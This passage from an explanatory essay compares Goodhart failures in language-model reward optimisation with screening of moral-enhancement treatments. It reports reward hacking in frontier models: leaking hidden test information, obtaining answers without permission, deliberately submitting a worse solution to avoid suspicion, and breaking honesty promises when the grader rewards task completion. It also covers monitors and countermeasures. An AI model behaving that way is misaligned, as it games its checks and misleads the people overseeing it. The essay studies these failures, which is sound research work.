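
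best-of-*n*: gold score = distance × (α − β × distance)

reinforcement learning: gold score = distance × (α − β × log distance)

α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α is the rate at which the gold score rises at the start, and β determines how quickly the gains disappear. The score peaks at distance α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The formula is a straight line minus a squared term, so it has the same shape as the invented curve for the benefits of trust. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra adjustable number.

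Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula accurately predicted the gold scores. This extended the tested range from 2.4 to 3.2 on the formula's scale of distance.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. A single question can be much more erratic, as with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives the answers that won on the score of a small proxy with 12 million parameters:

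| Answers to choose from | Winning answer, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer chosen from ten was correct, but the one chosen from a larger set was nonsense. In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so this stand-in for the goal was itself an imperfect measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second gap, between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to *look* as if it were grasping a ball.

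### What made the proxy hold up longer

As the proxy's number of parameters grew, β shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size. These trends were regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak for proxies of different sizes.

More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. There was also weak evidence that proxies of different sizes hold up equally well under optimisation if they predict the gold model's choices equally well.

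The size of the language model seemed to have little effect on how much it exploited the proxy. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. The study compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that more capable models do not exploit a measure more.

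Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to get the same result. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

### Why the fall needs more than regression

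Gao and colleagues apply Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to the two parts of their formulas. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to distance. The gold score also did at first, but less steeply, and they interpret the difference in slope as regressional Goodhart.

As in a screen, regression alone can slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues prove this for cases where the gold score follows a bell curve and the noise either does too or is small and bounded. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise was of another kind or something besides regression contributed to the fall.

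They think it was mostly extremal Goodhart, and attribute the β term to it. Optimisation moves the language model towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may score length highly even where extra length no longer helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

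This reading is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Heavy-tailed noise would also explain a decline. If that noise were unrelated to the gold score, though, the theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that the decline would stop at the starting level, whereas the best-of-*n* formula keeps falling below it. If the formula holds at long distances, the worst errors must be concentrated in the worse answers, as one would expect when a proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on.

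### Traits that spread without a reward

Gao and colleagues measured only how good the answers were. Training also changes traits that nobody scored. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that one can read off an answer, it says:

change in the average level of the trait = covariance between the trait and how much more likely the training step makes each answer

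Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with about half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice sums and was rewarded only for choosing the right letter. Each question came with a hint from another person, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After only 100 updates on 1,600 questions, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint on a separate set of questions. Agreement was never rewarded directly, but with four options a hint that is right half the time is twice as likely to be correct as a guess, so copying the hint was correlated with reward.

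The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning. The change in its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that an answer shows it) is proportional to its reward advantage multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that already show it. A trick that appears in 1% of answers therefore spreads about 25 times more slowly at first than one with the same reward advantage that appears in half of them. A related formula predicted how much each part of the reward would improve. After the developers set its one constant from a single training run, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The formula also predicted how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. So this kind of training is somewhat predictable, at least for behaviours that developers already know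 to look for.

### Reward hacking in current models

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing the task, and it is common in the strongest models. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 show that both models do it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several cases. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to Anthropic's report, a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted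 a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Cases like these are vivid, but they don't show how far a model's ordinary good behaviour depends on the grader. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, designed an experiment to separate the two:

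1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the grader prefers one style of code and that another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

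The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better. If the two copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the grader influences the model's behaviour more than the other authority does. An earlier design with one authority at a time had failed because models inferred that the other authorities would want the same thing. When the researchers tested the paired design on models they had trained to please a known authority, it correctly identified that authority.

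They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership, though this trend was stronger on some sets than on others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed little during training.

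One test involved more than style. The model had made an explicit promise to be honest, and it could complete the task only by breaking it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per figure:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

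The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was also more honest than the early one when the documents said that honesty was rewarded, so training had made its honesty depend on the grader rather than simply making it lie more. These rates don't show how often the released o3 lies, because OpenAI had not yet given these versions safety training. The documents also drew attention to honesty, which probably reduced broken promises in both conditions.

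Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues examined versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the one that had learned to cheat.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

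One possible reason for the gap between o3 and Olmo is how varied their training was. In a run of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind can be reinforced by only about ten updates. Working out what the grader will reward helps on every kind, so it can be reinforced by all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an online post, presents a toy mathematical model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking. Nobody has shown that variety explains the gap between o3 and Olmo. If the prediction is right,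 though, it undermines a standard remedy, training on a wider range of situations so that no narrow trick earns much reward.

### How training differs from a one-off screen

Four differences make this regime harsher than a screen of 20 drugs or videos.

- The space is vastly larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 pieces. Most are gibberish, and no search covers more than a speck of them, but somewhere among them are answers that exploit almost any flaw in a reward model. Gao and colleagues could try 60,000 answers to one question, which no laboratory could do with nasal sprays.
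- The feedback repeats. A screen picks a winner and stops, but each training step starts from the result of the one before. Even the short run in the experiment with hints scored 12,800 answers over 100 rounds of selection, so a slight advantage for copying could build up.
- Training creates new options as it goes. Best-of-*n* can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as it was, so it stays among the answers the original model would write now and then. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, and answers that the original model would practically never have written can become the norm. This isn't necessary for a fall, since the gold score also fell under best-of-*n*, but it takes the model further from anything the proxy learned to judge.
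- The learner can act on the score. A drug cannot read the trial protocol. Saved versions of o3 searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

A toy experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate its grader directly. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained a small model on its own 0-to-9 ratings of its answers. The 60 runs produced very different results, and in one of them the model learned to state that its answer was a complete draft worth full marks. Gao and colleagues had excluded this kind of manipulation, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak for it. They warned that their formulas might break down once models became capable enough, and the cheating in GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos suggests that this warning now applies.

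### How far the countermeasures work

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, measured by KL divergence. The penalty made the model stop moving sooner, so its effect on the gold score was the same as ending training early. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result. If the scores were heavy-tailed, the problem would be worse, because a small KL divergence would then guarantee nothing about the gold score.

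Stopping training early works well if the developer knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they could easily compute it. A developer without a gold score has to keep paying people to judge new answers, which the reward model was meant to avoid. Maier and colleagues add that stopping early departs from the objective, so the finished model does not fully maximise the score it was trained on. That may be welcome when the score is wrong, but it also means nobody can infer the model's behaviour from the objective.

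A better reward model delays the fall. Developers can improve the model by making it larger or by retraining it on new comparisons as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning formula that *k* rounds of retraining, each covering an equal part of the distance, would make the peak *k* times as high and *k* times as far out, assuming that α and β stay the same each round and that the distances add up. They expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds. Retraining would also leave the regressional part unchanged.

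Combining several reward models should help for the same reason that using two economic games is better than using one, provided the models' errors are unrelated. Models trained on the same comparisons probably share many of their errors, so the gain could be small.

Changing the question that the grader answers can help more. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. When the reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. When the reward depended on a verdict about a behaviour planted in the target, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but the auditor still needed practice on harmless targets to keep false alarms rare.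 With half its training on harmless targets, the auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

Subtracting reward for the hacks that a monitor catches is risky, because training then favours the hacks it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training. In their experiments, this also removed hacks that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the task. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

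OpenAI has instead rewarded good traits directly, in scenarios that test, for example, whether a model admits uncertainty when it could overstate a scientific conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the benefits spread well beyond the situations used in training. That is encouraging, but a grader scores these traits too, so a model that had learned to anticipate graders would also do well. Højmark and colleagues warn that high marks on tests of good behaviour cannot show whether a model would keep behaving well without a grader.

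## Can a small screen fail the way strong optimisation does?

A laboratory that screens 20 nasal sprays does nothing like the repeated adjustment that trains a language model, so its researchers might assume that they cannot fail as badly. Their argument would go like this:

1. A screen picks among few options.
2. The options change people only slightly.
3. Within that range, the proxy tracks the goal.

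In the running example, the winner may therefore disappoint, but it is very unlikely to do serious harm. It has about a 35% chance of leaving people morally worse, but less than a 1% chance of leaving them worse by 0.3 standard deviations or more. But these figures depend on all three premises, and each premise can fail in a study that looks small.

### Screening in rounds

Choosing the best of 20 candidates applies 2.0 nats of selection pressure, but researchers rarely stop after one choice. They create variations of the winner and test them against each other. The teams in Lai's contest to reduce implicit bias did something like this when they revised their entries between studies.

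The pressures of successive rounds add up, because the probability of a series of choices is the product of the separate probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. Five rounds of 20 candidates can therefore apply up to 10.2 nats, about as much as picking the best of 60,000 at once. The table shows how far the winner moves people, assuming that each round starts from the last winner and that the gains add up. It also assumes that the new variations' true effects, measured relative to the last winner, average zero with a spread of 0.15. Every trial has 30 people per group.

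| Procedure | People tested | Pressure in nats, at most | True effect on money sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 20 | 1,200 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| One round of 100 | 6,000 | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| Five rounds of 20 | 6,000 | 10.2 | 0.70 |
| Ten rounds of 20 | 12,000 | 20.5 | 1.41 |

Testing 100 candidates at once takes as many people as five rounds of 20, but the five rounds move the winner almost four times as far. A larger single screen can only find candidates further out in the existing range, whereas each new round shifts the whole range. In the earlier example of a curved benefit, which peaks at a shift of 1, repeated screening passes the peak in the eighth round.

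A team can also get a larger effect without more testing. If it combined the five best candidates from one screen of 20, and their effects added up, the mixture would have a true effect of about 0.46, more than three times the winner's. If the effect grew in proportion to the dose, doubling the winner's dose three times would raise its true effect from 0.14 to 1.12.

Gains probably don't simply add up. Drugs interfere with each other, larger doses often stop adding anything, and trust game players can send at most 12 units. The best data on repeated selection come from software. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions for a task. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best replaced the current one if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored versions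 on 600 questions not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was often a real improvement. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting.

A series of screens may run out of improvements long before it reaches a dangerous region, but it can still do harm after that. Hu and Tang prove that if every new version is slightly and equally harmful, and each round uses fresh test questions, a loop that keeps whatever scores best gets steadily worse while every change registers as a gain.

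The same would happen with people. Suppose a team has a good intervention and tests four modifications in each round, each of which makes it worse by 0.05. The team gives each modification to 30 new people and the current version to another 30, then adopts the modification that scores best if it beats the current version. At least one modification will score higher by luck about 73% of the time, so after ten rounds the intervention will be worse by about 0.37, while the team will have recorded about seven improvements.

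Hu and Tang saw such declines in their exploratory runs but not in their larger preregistered study, which reused the same questions in every round. In that study, the loops' scores mostly overstated their progress. When the loop selected on 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

### AI systems that propose and pre-test candidates

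Most screens have so far been small because running many rounds on people is slow and expensive. AI is removing part of that limit. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written by a language model raised more money than those written by people. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that designed, ran, analysed and wrote up an online psychology experiment with 288 participants in about 17 hours of computing time, excluding data collection.

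Researchers can also replace the participants with a language model. They give the model a person's profile, show it a message, and ask how that person would respond. They repeat this for thousands of profiles, with and without the message, and the difference between the averages is the simulated effect. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) suggests running the first searches on simulated people and reserving human participants for the candidates that survive. Jagadish (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, ran the same system entirely on simulated behaviour and found that some of the resulting theories also held for humans. These projects search for theories of behaviour, but a search for moral enhancers could follow the same plan.

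Suppose a model writes 2,000 messages, and researchers use simulated participants to pick the best 20, then test those on 1,200 people. If the simulated effects have a correlation of 0.5 with the true ones, the winner's true effect on the proxy averages 0.31 instead of 0.14. The pressure rises from 2.0 to 6.6 nats, although the trial on people is no bigger. A series of such screens would pass the peak of the curved benefit in its fourth round instead of its eighth.

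The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and possibly a cautious one. A team led by Ashwini Ashokkumar asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports that its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the observed effects for the experimenters' 156 main comparisons. But those experiments covered many subjects, and ranking 2,000 messages that all have the same aim is probably harder.

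The predicted effect sizes are much less reliable than the ranking. According to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as big as the real ones. Other models have underestimated effects. Spotify researchers found that GPT-4o mini recovered only 39% of the effect that different headlines had on clicks. Shao and colleagues simulated two experiments on social norms with the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. They found that information about what other people think changed the simulated participants' beliefs by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people.

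Shao and colleagues also found that GPT-4 came within a fixed margin of the human result in 58 comparisons, but that predicting no effect every time would have succeeded in 42 of those. GPT-4 succeeded in 16 of the other comparisons, where a model that ignored the treatments would be expected to succeed in fewer than two, so its predictions did contain real information. A simulated result is still a poor test of whether a candidate works at all. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models produced significant effects for up to 83% of the findings that had not been significant in people. A team that kept every candidate with a significant simulated effect could therefore keep most of those that would show no significant effect in people.

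In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran such a screen, testing four ways of getting 13,835 simulated users to engage with reliable news. All four worked, and the winner, which moved news posts to the top of the feed, raised engagement from 0.03 actions per step to 1.62. They compared two of the other interventions with a human study and found similar results, but they did not compare the winner. People do pay more attention to the top of a feed, though a model that reads the whole feed as one long text may exaggerate this effect. Only a human trial could show how much of the increase is real.

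The most worrying result for a screen of moral enhancers concerns proxy validity. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated the large climate study in which messages that strengthened people's beliefs did not get them to plant more trees. Across interventions, the correlation between the effect on belief and the effect on tree planting was −0.03 among real participants and 0.82 among participants simulated with GPT-4o mini, using the prompt that gave the most accurate effects overall. A team that estimated *r* from this simulation would wrongly conclude that attitudes are an excellent proxy for conduct.

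Li and Ji also tried choosing the prompt whose simulated answers were closest to real people's answers, which is a check researchers can usually run. The chosen prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 cases, so selecting on realistic answers, a proxy for accurate effects, failed here. Li and Ji used three small, older models, and newer ones may do better.

Simulated participants also cannot take drugs. Researchers could tell a model that the person it is playing has inhaled oxytocin, but its answer would depend on what it has read about oxytocin, including two decades of overstated results. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* argues more generally that simulated results are least trustworthy for treatments unlike those already tested on people, which is also where simulation would save the most work. For now, AI can greatly enlarge a screen of messages,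 videos and exercises, but it can do much less for drugs and brain stimulation.

### One powerful candidate

Extremal failure depends on how far a treatment moves people, so the number of candidates matters less than it seems. Selection pressure measures how unusual the chosen treatment is among the candidates. In language-model training, selection pressure and the size of the change coincide, because training changes the model itself and the KL divergence measures that change. In a screen, researchers select a treatment, and the treatment then changes people.

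One can also measure the change in people in nats. If treated and untreated people's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the KL divergence between them is *d*²/2. That is only 0.01 nats for the running screen's winner, which has a true effect of 0.14. For a drug that shifts people by 3 standard deviations, it is 4.5 nats, even if the drug was the only candidate and there was no selection.

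So the premise that the options change people only slightly has to hold for every candidate that might win. It probably holds for most of them. Two decades of work on oxytocin found no reliable effect close to that size. But researchers have also proposed amphetamines, psychedelics and implanted electrodes, and there is no reason to assume their effects are small. If one candidate in 200 had a very large effect, a screen of 20 would include one about 10% of the time, and ten such screens would include at least one 63% of the time. The screen would almost certainly rank that candidate first, because it selects the largest measured effect, but the trust game's 12-unit limit would hide how large the effect was.

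### Raising the score by another route

Even a weak candidate can raise the score without improving anyone. This is causal Goodhart, and it can happen even when the shift is small. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several versions, two of which matter for trials.

In "metric manipulation", something changes the measure without changing the goal. A participant who guesses that the experimenter hopes for generosity may send more money to be helpful. A placebo prevents this if people can't tell which treatment they got, because both groups then make the same guesses. That is hard to ensure for a psychedelic, a current that tingles, or a video that is obviously about kindness. Simulated participants have a similar problem. In 20 out of 20 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified one of the two published experiments that Shao and colleagues simulated, although it could not reproduce the figure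 that the experiment's participants had been told.

A drug might also make people care less about losing money. They would then send more in the trust game, give more in the dictator game and donate more to charity, so adding more small-stakes games would make the result look more convincing. The risk game would detect some of this. A team could learn more by testing whether the same people also work less hard for money, which would suggest that they care less about money rather than that they have become more virtuous.

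The other version involves a "shared cause". In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, scores on two school tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. Once a teacher has trained everybody in that skill, the remaining differences in scores have other causes, so one score predicts the other less well. The pupils need not be worse off, but selecting by the score becomes less useful.

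This matters most for screening in rounds. The first winner might raise transfers by making people warmer towards strangers, which would also be good outside the laboratory. In later rounds, further increases have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a taste for risk or an indifference to money. If proxy validity starts at 0.4 and halves in every round, five rounds raise the money sent by 0.70 and produce a moral effect of 0.11, half of it in the first round. With a constant validity of 0.4, the moral effect would be 0.28. If validity turned negative, every further round would do harm on average, but the scores would look just as good.

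### When one trial in twenty is faulty

A candidate can score highly for reasons unrelated to the candidate itself, as probably happened in the sealed-envelope study of oxytocin because the experimenter was unblinded. Suppose that 5% of trials have an artefact of this kind, which adds 2 standard deviations to the score.

The chance that none of 20 trials is faulty is 0.95^20, or 36%, so 64% of screens contain at least one faulty trial. In those screens, a faulty trial almost always wins, because the best estimate among the sound trials averages about 0.55 and chance seldom moves an estimate by more than 0.5. The winner is then little better than a candidate picked at random. The table shows the winner's average true effect on the money sent, with 30 people per group.

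| Candidates | Chance of at least one faulty trial | Winner's true effect, no faulty trials | Winner's true effect, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Testing more candidates normally finds a better one. With faulty trials this benefit disappears, because each extra candidate adds another chance of an artefact. Larger groups would improve the choice among candidates whose trials were sound, but would not make faulty trials rarer.

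This is the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues proved for very strong selection. Here it occurs at only 2.0 nats, because large errors are common enough that 20 draws will usually include one.

Nobody knows what share of trials in this field are faulty. If it were 1%, a screen of 20 would contain at least one faulty trial 18% of the time. Smaller artefacts do less damage but are harder to notice, because a result of 0.8, for example, looks like a discovery. An artefact of that size would still beat all 19 sound trials about three times in four.

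Shrinkage helps as little here as it would have with the sealed envelopes, since a faulty estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.50 and still ranks first. Arbital warns that a search over a very wide range of options will find any large flaw in the prior, and here a search of 20 candidates is wide enough to do so.

### Retesting, monitoring and stopping

Researchers would reply that nobody goes straight from a screen to general use. They retest winners and monitor side effects, and people who don't like a treatment can stop taking it.

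Retesting works very well against faults in one laboratory's procedure. In a retest with 100 people per group, an artefact of 2 would fall close to zero, and the team could easily move on to the next candidate. With a 5% fault rate, at most two of 20 trials are faulty in about 92% of screens, so retesting the top three would nearly always include the highest-scoring candidate from a sound trial. This is a large advantage over an AI training run, where a flaw in the grader can shape thousands of updates before anybody checks.

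Retesting does not expose an artefact that the treatment itself causes, such as carelessness with money. If participants can feel a current on their scalp in the first laboratory, they can feel it in the second too. Retesting also has to cover the whole series of screens, because a retest of only the latest modification may miss a slow decline over the earlier ones. Hu and Tang compared the starting version with the final one on 64 questions never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. The equivalent in a trial is to compare the final intervention with the original one, and with a placebo, in new people.

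Monitoring side effects catches nausea, insomnia and suicidal thoughts, because the treated person suffers from them and reports them. It is much worse at detecting moral harm. Someone who has become too trusting may feel better, and if a drug makes a person less fair, the harm falls on other people. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the participants' partners, colleagues or creditors.

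The freedom to stop taking a pill is a safeguard if its effects wear off overnight. It protects people less when a treatment alters the judgement they would use to decide whether to stop, as a drug that dulls the fear of being cheated might. It does not protect anyone whom a court or an employer requires to take the treatment.

All three safeguards fail when wide adoption changes how other people behave. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of windmills, which slow the wind if someone builds enough of them, so a model based on the old wind speeds no longer holds. The same can happen with trust. Suppose an investor sends all 12 units, honest partners return half of the tripled sum, and cheats return nothing. The investor gains 6 units from an honest partner and loses 12 to a cheat. If 20% of partners cheat, sending everything gains 2.4 units on average, and a trial would correctly show that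 people who trust others do better. If everybody took the drug, cheats would earn more, and some honest people might start cheating. At 40% cheats, sending everything loses the investor 1.2 units on average.

A trial that tests people one by one can't show this, however many it includes, because its participants are too few to change what everybody else does. Researchers would have to treat whole communities and compare them with others. Simulated communities are not yet a good substitute. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulation in which an election message on a social network had a much smaller effect on people who saw only their friends' posts than it did in the original Facebook experiment.

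Persson and Savulescu could not avoid the problem by keeping moral enhancement rare, because a treatment meant to stop a tiny minority from destroying the world would have to reach nearly everyone. Rare use would be an option for anyone who wanted moral enhancement for individual patients.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Most differences between a screen and AI training are matters of degree. A laboratory that adds candidates, repeats its rounds or raises the dose moves towards the conditions of AI training, and language models make the first two much easier. The speed of feedback also differs in degree, but by a very large margin. A round of human trials takes months, which leaves time to notice that something is wrong.

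Screening differs in kind from AI training in which the search itself changes the model, because selecting a treatment is separate from changing a person. A team can search hard for a treatment and still change people very little, if it limits the dose and rejects candidates with very large effects. AI developers don't have that option in such training. The separation also means that a very small search can lead to great harm, so a team can't infer safety from the size of its screen.

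The other difference of kind is that nothing in an ordinary screen learns from the score. Participants can't, because each round recruits new ones, who never find out which behaviour won. If a team lets an AI system propose the candidates and trains it on how much money participants send, reward hacking becomes possible. The system could raise its score by writing messages that make people kinder, or by writing messages that hint at what the experimenter hopes to see.
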